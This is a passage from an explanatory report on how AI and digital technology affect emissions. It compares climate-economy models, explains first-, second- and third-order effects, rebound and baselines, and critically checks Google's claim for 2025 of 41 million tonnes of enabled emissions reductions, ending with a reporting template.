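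This doesn't free the result from assumptions, because the researchers set the strength of these effects to match two visions of the future. In one, AI resembles earlier ICT, and output per person grows by 2.1% a year, compared with 1.8% in 2100 without AI. In the other, AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, and growth reaches 4.1%. With little climate policy, the results for 2100 are:

| | No AI boost | AI like earlier ICT | AI like the Industrial Revolution |
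|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| CO2 emissions, billion tonnes a year | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Added by a larger economy | – | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by computing | – | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Removed by helpful applications | – | about 8 | about 12 |
| Extra warming | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

Growth adds emissions in this model too, but not vastly more than computing does. If AI transforms the economy, computing adds about twice as many emissions as the rest of the extra output. Computing emits 9.9 or 40.4 billion tonnes in 2100, compared with 1.25 billion from all data centres in the standard En-ROADS scenario. The gap arises largely because Ye, Tol and Wang tie emissions, including those from manufacturing equipment, to the amount invested in AI. In En-ROADS, the spread of computing slows as fewer useful applications remain.

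Neither approach's projections for 2100 can be tested yet, but the assumption behind the 40 billion tonnes deserves scrutiny, because that is about as much CO2 as the whole world now emits in a year. Ye, Tol and Wang report that in the fast-growth case the temperature depends strongly on how quickly AI equipment becomes cleaner. If power companies stop using fossil fuels well before 2100, most of the computing emissions disappear.

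The savings from helpful applications in the table are also an input to the model, so any exaggeration in the industry estimates makes AI look better in the results. The researchers set these savings at 3 billion tonnes in 2035, between the estimates of Stern and colleagues and the IEA. To cancel AI's extra emissions, applications would have to lower emissions per unit of economic activity by about 28% in the slower case and 90% in the faster one.

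### Scenarios in which digital technology helps or hinders

Wilson and colleagues instead left economic growth unchanged and varied how people use energy. Their integrated assessment model, MESSAGEiX, starts from SSP2, the middle-of-the-road pathway among the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. Climate researchers use these five storylines to describe how population, wealth and technology might develop. The study compared SSP2 with two "Enable" scenarios, in which digital technology supports climate goals, and two "Undermine" scenarios, in which it works against them. Each pair has a cautious and an extreme version.

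The inputs come from studies of digital applications. For example, lorries in eastern Europe in 2050 use 17% more energy than in the reference in the worst scenario and 17% less in the best. Home air conditioning in part of Asia uses 12% more energy in the worst scenario and 24% less in the best. Data centres and networks in western Europe use more than four times as much energy in the worst scenario as in the best. Smart charging can shift 20% of electric cars' demand to a better time in the best scenario but only 3% in the worst.

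The team ran these scenarios under current climate policies and under a policy to limit warming to 2°C. As noted earlier, world electricity supply in 2050 differs by a factor of two between the best and worst extremes. With helpful digitalisation and current policies, wind and solar power approach 60% of the electricity supply. With harmful digitalisation, emissions rise further in the Middle East, Africa and Latin America but still fall strongly in Europe.

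The preprint *Digitalisation and AI impacts on energy transitions and climate targets* concludes that the uncertainty about digital technology is about as large as the combined uncertainty about population, economic growth and other technology in standard climate scenarios. Applications in transport and buildings carry about five times the emissions risk of data centres and networks. The preprint also judges existing near-term estimates of AI's effects to be too optimistic.

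Transport, especially petrol and diesel cars, accounts for the largest part of the difference in emissions. In the worst scenario, cheap ride-hailing and other travel services draw people away from buses, walking and cycling. In the best one, cities plan shared electric transport as a system. Charlie Wilson, who led the work, told Digital Futures' *Modelling the Digital* that the largest opportunity the team analysed was car-free travel organised through digital platforms. He said the largest risk was greater dependence on cars, including automated vehicles that people use as offices or private cinemas.

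In the 2006 simulation by Hilty and colleagues, by contrast, ICT reduced car traffic. The model did not include self-driving cars, and it assumed that busy roads would slow cars down and that public transport had slightly more room for efficiency gains. The comparison suggests that the effect of digital technology on car traffic depends as much on conditions that cities can influence, such as road space and the quality of public transport, as on the technology.

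*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* focuses on AI and covers a shorter period. The researchers asked experts from universities, companies and other organisations how AI might change the energy system, and used their answers as inputs to a different integrated assessment model. Total CO2 emissions up to 2040 ranged from 11% above a baseline without AI to 1.4% below it. If baseline emissions stayed near 40 billion tonnes a year, that would be about 4 billion tonnes more or 0.6 billion tonnes less each year.

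The range is lopsided partly because the experts were very unsure about AI's harms. In the study's supplementary tables, their estimates of the change in passenger transport demand by 2040 run from a 16% fall to an 81% rise, with a middle estimate of a 22% rise. Their estimates of AI's electricity use in 2040 run from 3% to 27% of the world's total consumption in 2024. Their high estimate for efficiency gains in fossil-fuel extraction is 55%, five times the middle estimate. *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* combines several such high values in one scenario, so the 11% at the top of the range describes what happens if many uncertain things turn out badly at once.

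The benefits look small compared with the 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year that Stern and colleagues expect by 2035, though the experts' list mainly covers energy, transport and industrial goods and leaves out food.

Other researchers are adding digital change to the storylines so that different teams can use the same assumptions. Fan, Wilson and colleagues (2025) find that digital technology spreads furthest in SSP5, a future of rapid growth, and least in SSP3, where countries cooperate little. In SSP3, up to 45% of the world's people still live in countries with low digital transformation in 2050. This is also a social effect, because they would gain little from digital services while still living with the climate that everyone's emissions produce.

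*Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* extends electricity projections to 2050 for all five storylines. It draws on three periods since 2010 in which computing demand and efficiency gains developed differently, rather than treating the latest boom as the only possible trend.

### Adding up output industry by industry

*Watts and Bots* (Harding and Moreno-Cruz, 2024) uses simple arithmetic to estimate how AI-driven productivity changes energy use in the United States. It starts with scores for how much AI could help with each of 19,265 work tasks. It averages these scores for each occupation and then for each of 55 industries, weighting occupations by how much the industry spends on their wages.

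To convert exposure into productivity gains, they followed Acemoglu in assuming that firms find it profitable to use AI for 23% of the exposed tasks and save 27% of the labour cost on those. Multiplying the two gives a labour cost saving of about 6% on exposed work. They then assumed that each industry's output rises in line with its productivity, its energy use with its output, and its emissions with its energy use.

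In education, for example, AI raises the industry's output of $332 billion by 0.233%, or $0.774 billion. Each billion dollars of output uses 16.13 petajoules (PJ) of energy, so energy use rises by about 12.5 PJ. At 4.1 thousand tonnes of CO2 per petajoule, emissions rise by 51,000 tonnes.

Across all industries, energy use rises by 28 PJ (7.8 TWh) a year, or 0.03% of American energy use. Emissions rise by about 900,000 tonnes, or 0.02%. With data projected to 2023 instead of the original 2014 data, the increases are slightly smaller, at 24 PJ and 790,000 tonnes.

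Education makes up almost half of the energy increase, which looks like a problem in the data. The figures imply that American education uses about 5,400 PJ a year, nearly 6% of the country's energy, which seems too much for schools and universities. The emissions total is less affected because education contributes only about 6% of it.

The phrase "per year" can also mislead. The calculation applies AI's productivity gain once, so the economy uses 28 PJ more every year than it otherwise would. It doesn't show the increase growing by another 28 PJ each year, although Harding and Moreno-Cruz write that the United States would need 0.9 gigawatts of additional generating capacity "annually".

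The researchers list the likely errors and their direction. Leaving out new tasks and AI's effect on machinery makes the estimate too low, while leaving out improvements in energy efficiency and using old data makes it too high. Assuming fixed prices could push it either way, because the calculation then doesn't account for customers buying more when a product becomes cheaper, or workers moving to another industry. Google funded the study but, according to the researchers, had no role in the design or the findings.

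Harding and Moreno-Cruz's result is about one-eightieth of the 630 TWh that He and colleagues estimated in 2026 from occupational data for the same country. Their figure is so small more because of the size of the productivity gains than because of the method. Harding and Moreno-Cruz used a cautious estimate of what AI could do profitably, and no industry in their study gains more than 0.233%. He and colleagues assumed full adoption and large increases in activity in industry and transport. If every industry in Harding and Moreno-Cruz's study gained 25% instead, the same arithmetic would give a 25% rise in energy use.

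### Why the results differ

| Study | What AI or ICT can change | Economic growth | Place and period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilty and colleagues | Energy, materials and transport per unit of GDP | Fixed in each scenario | EU, 2000–2020 | −26% to +32%, depending on the indicator |
| Sterman and Turliuk | Data-centre use and GDP | Chosen by the user | World, to 2100 | Data centres +0.1°C; 25% larger economy +0.3°C |
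| Ye, Tol and Wang | GDP, computing and emissions per unit of activity | Calculated, but set to match two futures | World, to 2100 | +0.1°C or +0.8°C |
| Wilson and colleagues | Energy demand and the electricity system | Same in all scenarios | World, to 2050 | Electricity supply differs by a factor of two |
| *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* | Energy costs, transport demand and AI's electricity use | Not among the listed inputs | World, to 2040 | Total CO2 −1.4% to +11% |
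| Harding and Moreno-Cruz | Output only | Derived from work tasks | United States, one-time gain | Energy use +0.03% |

A calculated growth estimate is not automatically better than an assumed one. Harding and Moreno-Cruz derived theirs from thousands of tasks, but it still depends on two percentages, one for profitable use and one for cost savings. A 25% boost chosen by hand is at least easy to see and change. In either case, the assessor should identify which numbers determine the growth estimate and check what evidence supports them.

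A study that ends early can miss most of the effect. An extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year makes the economy about 4% larger by 2040 but 25% larger by 2100. In a longer study, the modeller must also guess how clean electricity will be in 70 years. A cleaner energy supply reduces the warming from each extra unit of output, so a large warming effect from growth in 2100 implies a world that still burns a lot of fossil fuel.

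Climate policy changes the answers so much because a larger economy can't emit more under a firm limit on emissions, so the extra pressure raises costs instead. In the work by Wilson and colleagues, helpful digitalisation under strong climate policy halves the investment the energy system needs, to $35 trillion, and brings the year of net-zero emissions forward to as early as 2047. Harmful digitalisation uses up more of the carbon budget early on, and the chance of staying below 2°C falls almost below the roughly two-in-three level that climate scientists call "likely".

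Ye, Tol and Wang find something similar for welfare. With little climate policy, the damage from AI's extra warming cancels about a fifth of AI's economic benefit if AI resembles earlier ICT, and a quarter if it resembles the Industrial Revolution. A carbon tax set to maximize welfare in their model reduces these shares to about 4% and 1%. The tax also raises investment in AI, because less future profit is lost to climate damage. This last effect is less certain, because real investors may not plan as far ahead as the model's planner.

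Several of the studies don't isolate the effect of AI. Hilty and colleagues compared Europe with a scenario in which its ICT stayed as it was in 2000, and Wilson and colleagues included all digital applications, among them ride-hailing apps that need little AI. Sterman and Turliuk's growth boost is specific to AI, but their data-centre figure is not. Quoting these results as the effect of AI attributes to it the effects of decades of other software. To isolate AI, a modeller would have to compare a future with AI to one in which digital technology keeps improving without it, and that second future would also have to be invented.

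## Combining the three orders and checking a published claim

An assessor who has a figure for each order usually wants a total. For the office building, the sum takes three lines, in tonnes of CO2e a year:

| Effect of AI control | Order | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Less heating fuel burned | Second | −20 |
| Sensors, servers and computing | First | +3 |
| Warmer rooms | Third | +5 |
| Total | | −12 |

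The assessor can add these lines because they all cover the same building and the same year, use the same unit, and are measured against the same baseline, the old manual controls. If any of these conditions fails, the total can be badly wrong.

Suppose that making the equipment caused 20 tonnes of emissions and that running it adds 1 tonne a year. Spreading the 20 tonnes over ten years and adding the 1 tonne gives the 3 tonnes in the table. If the assessor instead put all 20 tonnes in the first year, the AI would seem to raise emissions by 6 tonnes that year and cut them by 14 tonnes in each of the next nine. Both versions give 120 tonnes saved over the decade, but in the second, the first year alone would understate the average annual saving and any later year would overstate it.

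Double counting is harder to spot. A saving calculated from the gas bill is 15 tonnes, because the bill already includes the gas burned for warmer rooms. Subtracting those 5 tonnes again would leave a net saving of 7 tonnes instead of 12. The same problem arises in large models. Data centres are commercial buildings, so Wilson and colleagues removed data centre electricity from the buildings part of the model before adding a separate projection for it.

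The three lines also differ in reliability, because the baseline and the rebound are harder to establish than the servers' electricity use. If the fuel saving is between 14 and 26 tonnes and rebound cancels between none and half of it, the net saving could be anywhere from 4 to 23 tonnes. A report should give that range and mark which lines were measured and which were modelled.

### Which order decides the sign

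Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Assumption changed | Net effect, t CO2e a year |
|---|---|
| None | 12 saved |
| The AI system's footprint doubles | 9 saved |
| The fuel saving is half as large, with the same 25% rebound | 4.5 saved |
| The owner would otherwise have fitted an ordinary thermostat that saves 12 t | 0 |
| Occupants use 10% more warmth, not 2.8% more | 1 added |
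| The owner would otherwise have insulated and halved emissions | 88 added |

The AI system's footprint would have to grow fivefold to cancel the benefit. A different baseline or a change in the occupants' behaviour can cancel it much more easily. The zero in the fourth row slightly understates the AI's benefit, because an ordinary thermostat also makes heating cheaper and would lead to some rebound. With the same 25% rebound, the thermostat would save 9 tonnes and the AI would save 3 tonnes more.

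First-order effects matter more when each use saves very little. If a large general model writes heating tips that hardly anyone follows, the environmental impact of the computing could easily outweigh the saving.

### How complete current assessments are

Few published studies could fill in all three lines. The most thorough count is in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*. The reviewers searched an index of journal articles, a preprint server and a series of economics working papers for English-language work published from 2010 to the end of 2024, and followed citations to find more recent studies. Of 6,655 records, they kept 1,291 studies, 523 on the environment and 768 on human well-being. They screened without seeing the names of authors or journals and excluded studies with a critical risk of bias.

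The reviewers then coded each study by the kind of impact, the level at which it arises, the method, the scale, and whether its authors described AI's effects as mostly positive, negative or neutral. They used Microsoft's Copilot to help extract data from the least relevant studies, about 30% of the sample, and checked every entry against the original.

Energy use and CO2 emissions account for 72% of the environmental studies. Fewer than 5% deal with water, and studies of materials, land and biodiversity are rare. Applications are the subject of 58% of the studies and systemic effects of 11%, which leaves about 31% for computing. Of the fewer than 60 studies of systemic effects, 31%, or about 18, discuss rebound, and the reviewers describe this research as mostly conceptual.

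They found no study that explicitly assessed whether AI strengthens high-emission industries such as fossil fuels. The economic model of AI in oil and gas production appeared later, in August 2026.

Of the environmental studies, 82% describe AI's effects as positive and 8% as negative. Even among studies of computing, 69% are positive, because many of them highlight efficiency improvements. These percentages count studies, so they show what researchers chose to examine and how they judged it, not how likely AI is to help the environment.

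Studies of human well-being are more divided, with 44% positive and 46% negative. Most studies of income (55%) and health (51%) are positive, while most studies of inequality (57%) and social cohesion (51%) are negative. Of the studies on employment, 48% are negative. Of the few studies at the computing level, 73% are negative.

Some of the well-being results suggest opposite effects. Experiments suggest that AI helps novices and weaker performers most, which could narrow gaps between workers. But junior jobs also seem the most exposed to automation, so some novices may not get the jobs in which AI would have helped them. One study of 137 countries found that current and expected life satisfaction were lower where AI adoption was higher. The reviewers suspect that worry about jobs, income and privacy is the cause, but a correlation across countries can't establish that.

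Classifying a study as positive or negative takes judgement, as the reviewers acknowledge, and industry may have influenced some of the research. The search also ended before AI agents came into wide use. Still, the gaps are so large that misclassifying a few studies would hardly change the result.

### Avoided emissions in company reports

Companies often publish a second-order figure, such as avoided emissions, next to their own footprint. According to Keslio's *Avoided emissions*, a software vendor's glossary entry, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's existing Scope 3 standard requires companies that report avoided emissions to do so separately from Scopes 1, 2 and 3.

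The World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), one of the bodies behind the Protocol, issued more detailed, non-binding guidance in 2023. Under that guidance, companies should not present avoided emissions as offsets to their own footprint or use them in net zero claims, according to Global ELR's *wbscd publishes new guidance on avoided emissions* (2023). An updated edition, *Guidance on Avoided Emissions* (2025), refines the definitions and adds detail on data quality and monitoring.

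The GHG Protocol is moving towards separate statements for physical emissions, for emissions adjusted by contracts such as clean power purchases, and for the effects of a company's actions. A draft from GHG Protocol (2025) lists avoided emissions from sold products in the third. None of this is final, and GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments* (2026) states that its contents may change.

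The office example can subtract a first-order figure from a second-order one because both come from the same comparison of one building with and without AI. A company's footprint comes from a different method, which assigns the company a share of existing emissions. Gillenwater and Broekhoff (2026), in *A reporting statement for corporate mitigation intervention impacts*, call this allocational accounting and argue against adding its results to avoided emissions or subtracting one from the other.

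Their example of how the two methods diverge is Scope 3, where companies often estimate suppliers' emissions from the amount they spend. If a company pays more for a cleaner product, its reported Scope 3 emissions can rise even though actual emissions have fallen. Subtracting avoided emissions from such a footprint gives a number that doesn't correspond to any change in the atmosphere.

Gillenwater and Broekhoff would also restrict what companies may claim. They would count an action only if it departs from business as usual at a significant cost to the company and a short, direct chain of causes links it to the result. A profitable product that the company would sell anyway would presumably fail the first test. That test seems right for rewarding companies' climate efforts but too strict for judging whether a product helps, since a profitable thermostat can still save gas.

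### Six questions to ask about a claim

Campaign groups have looked at how well the industry supports its claims. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) and several other organisations published an analysis by Ketan Joshi of statements that AI will benefit the climate. As Desmarais (2026), in *AI greenwashing*, reports, 26% of the claims cited academic papers and 36% cited no evidence at all. Green Web Foundation's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* therefore calls 74% of them unproven. That goes too far, because a claim that rests on a company's own measurements may be correct, and an academic paper may contain only a projection. An assessor has to examine the evidence itself:

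1. Which orders does the claim cover? Look for harmful applications as well as helpful ones, and check whether the footprint belongs to AI, to one product or to the whole company.
2. What is the baseline? Ask what the user would probably have done without the product, and whether other measures contributed to the saving.
3. Did somebody observe the saving, or is it a potential? "Could reduce" and "up to" usually indicate a potential, and a multiplied average lies somewhere in between.
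4. Whose data and methods are they? Check what the independent reviewer reviewed, if there was one.
5. What happens to demand? A saving per trip or per room leaves out extra trips and warmer rooms.
6. When do the costs and benefits fall? Emissions from building data centres come early, so a claim about one year can hide a carbon debt.

### Checking Google's claim of 41 million tonnes

On 30 June 2026 Google published its environmental report for 2025. Brandt (2026), the company's chief sustainability officer, writes in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that nine Google products helped individuals, cities and partners cut an estimated 41 million tonnes of CO2e in 2025, "roughly three times Google's own emissions". The products are Google Earth, Nest thermostats, the Solar API (a rooftop mapping service), Ignite Energy Access, fuel-efficient routing, alternative route suggestions,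 Green Light (which adjusts traffic lights), Contrails and Waymo's driverless taxis.

Google calls the 41 million tonnes "enabled emissions reductions", which are the opposite of enabled emissions. It also reports 58 million tonnes of "avoided emissions" in its own operations and supply chain, which is the difference between its footprint and what that footprint would have been without clean power and efficient hardware and software.

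The figure of 58 million tonnes is questionable because it seems to assume that Google would have done the same amount of computing with less efficient machines. Without the efficiency improvements, AI would have cost far more to run, and Google would surely have run less of it. The company's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025 alone.

**Orders covered.** The 41 million tonnes are helpful second-order effects. The claim leaves out third-order effects and harmful second-order effects, such as the emissions customers cause when they use AI tools for oil exploration. Internet Policy Review's *Not greenwashing, but still…* notes that neither Google nor Microsoft discloses the emissions from customers' use of its AI tools.

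The footprint on the other side of the comparison depends on Google's choice of boundary. Google uses an "ambition-based" total, which excludes some Scope 3 emissions and deducts some purchases that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol doesn't recognise. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* lists the emissions of Alphabet, Google's parent company, by scope, so anyone can calculate the alternatives:

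| Footprint for 2025 | Million t CO2e | 41 million t as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Google's "ambition-based" total | About 14 | About 3 |
| Scopes 1, 2 and 3, market-based electricity | 18.8 | 2.2 |
| Scopes 1, 2 and 3, location-based electricity | 31.2 | 1.3 |

The last footprint is slightly too low because its Scope 3 part still includes credit for clean power purchases. With this footprint, the savings would be smaller than Google's emissions if the company had overestimated the savings by about a third.

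The choice of boundary also affects how Google's year looks. Brandt emphasises that emissions from Google's own operations fell by 2%, while supply-chain emissions rose by 25%. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) leads with total emissions, which reached a record.

The comparison is unfair to Google in one respect, because its footprint includes everything the company does, from YouTube to office buildings, while the savings come from only nine products. Route planning probably uses very little of Google's computing, so those products could well save much more than they emit. But for the same reason, their savings can't justify the data centres that Google is building for its Gemini models. None of the nine is a chatbot, and Joshi's analysis found no case of a consumer chatbot leading to substantial, verifiable emissions cuts.

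**Baseline.** Each product has its own. Google's *AI for sustainability* gives figures and methods for four of them:

| Product | Saving in 2025, t CO2e | What Google compares |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-efficient routing | Over 3 million | Fuel used on the chosen route and predicted fuel use on the fastest one |
| Solar API | Over 1.3 million | Solar power from roofs that somebody looked up and the grid power it replaced |
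| Green Light | Over 13,000 | Fuel use at junctions before and after changes to the traffic lights |
| Contrails | About 3,000 | Modelled warming from flight paths that avoid contrails and from the cheapest paths |

The routing baseline is reasonable for drivers who would otherwise have followed the fastest route, but some would have chosen the economical route anyway. The solar baseline is much weaker. For recent years, Google counts a building if its owner obtained a solar permit within six months of a lookup. But a solar company may look up a roof because the owner has already asked for a quote, and many of those owners would have bought panels without the tool. Counting all their solar power attributes to the software a result that also depended on the panels, the installer and the customer.

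Waymo estimates the tailpipe emissions that each trip avoids relative to a baseline scenario. Its cars are electric, and a human driving an electric taxi would avoid the same emissions, so most of the saving comes from the electric car rather than the AI that drives it.

The claim is an estimate, but it covers a past year and products that people used, so it is much closer to an observed result than a forecast for 2035 would be. Green Light comes closest to an observed effect, because Google uses vehicle data from at least three weeks before and after each change to traffic-light timing. A school holiday could still alter traffic over such a short period. For Nest thermostats, Google applies average savings from studies in the United States and Britain to thermostats worldwide, although homes elsewhere differ in insulation, climate and heating habits.

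The four products in the table add up to about 4.3 million tonnes, roughly a tenth of the total. The other five account for nearly 37 million tonnes, so the claim depends mostly on them. A full check would start with the largest of the five, using the endnotes to Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026).

The savings estimates come from Google's own data and models. A paper by Google (2025) draws on existing guidance to set out principles for such estimates. The company says that outside partners reviewed the solar method, but that nobody has independently verified the data and claims for the four products.

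Ernst & Young carried out a limited review of Alphabet's emissions by scope and its energy and water use. A limited review consists mainly of analysis and questions to staff, and gives much less certainty than a full examination. The accountants express no conclusion on the rest of the environmental report. They did not review the 41 million tonnes or the "ambition-based" footprint, so the "three times" is a ratio of two unreviewed numbers.

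Even the reviewed footprint relies heavily on estimates, because suppliers' data cover only about 2% of emissions from purchased goods and services and 7% of those from capital goods such as servers and buildings.

Google calculates the routing saving trip by trip, so it would miss extra journeys by drivers whose trips have become cheaper. The Green Light estimate has the same weakness if smoother junctions attract more cars. Driverless taxis could create a lot of extra travel, as ride-hailing did. Google's notes on the four products in the table don't mention a deduction for extra demand or for the products' own computing.

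The figures cover the same calendar year but count equipment differently. The solar saving for 2025 includes panels installed since 2020, which is fair because they still produce power. Alphabet's footprint counts the emissions from making new servers in the year the company buys them, although they will run for years. This makes Google's ratio look worse in a year of heavy building.

Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable too. In Google's own paper, *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026) report savings of 26 million tonnes for 2024 from five products. The rise to 41 million is partly due to counting nine products instead. They also believe that AI's environmental benefits will "vastly outweigh its costs" if people develop it responsibly, but add that this outcome isn't guaranteed. The 2025 figures don't show whether the benefits will outweigh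 the costs.

An assessor should leave out Brandt's "three times" and report only the narrower statement that the evidence supports. Google estimates that nine of its products reduced their users' emissions by 41 million tonnes in 2025, though most of that figure was not independently checked. Alphabet's own emissions were 18.8 million tonnes using market-based accounting for electricity, or 31.2 million using location-based accounting.

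### A reporting template

A short table can keep the orders apart and show how far to trust each one. Four grades are enough:

- A: somebody measured the effect against a suitable comparison, and an independent party checked it.
- B: the figure comes mostly from measured data or established methods, with stated assumptions.
- C: the figure depends mainly on an assumed baseline, adoption rate or response.
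- Not assessed: nobody has estimated the effect.

Filled in for Google's claim, the template looks like this:

| Effect in 2025 | Figure | Baseline | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 18.8 or 31.2 million t CO2e for all of Alphabet; no separate figure for AI | None needed | Company accounts with a limited review | B |
| Second order, helpful | 41 million t CO2e saved | Differs by product | Company estimates | C |
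| Second order, harmful | None | – | – | Not assessed |
| Third order | None | – | – | Not assessed |
| Water (first order) | About 41 billion litres consumed by Alphabet | None needed | Company accounts with a limited review | B |
| Total | None, because the methods differ | – | – | – |

The first-order grade of B applies to the figure for Alphabet as a whole. As an estimate of AI's footprint alone, the same figure would get a C at best, because an assessor would have to guess AI's share. Social effects, such as data workers' pay or taxi drivers' jobs, need their own rows and units.

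The lines for the office building share a method, so the assessor can add them up and give the total the lowest grade of any line. Any line that wasn't assessed must say "not assessed", because otherwise anyone who adds up the column will treat it as zero.
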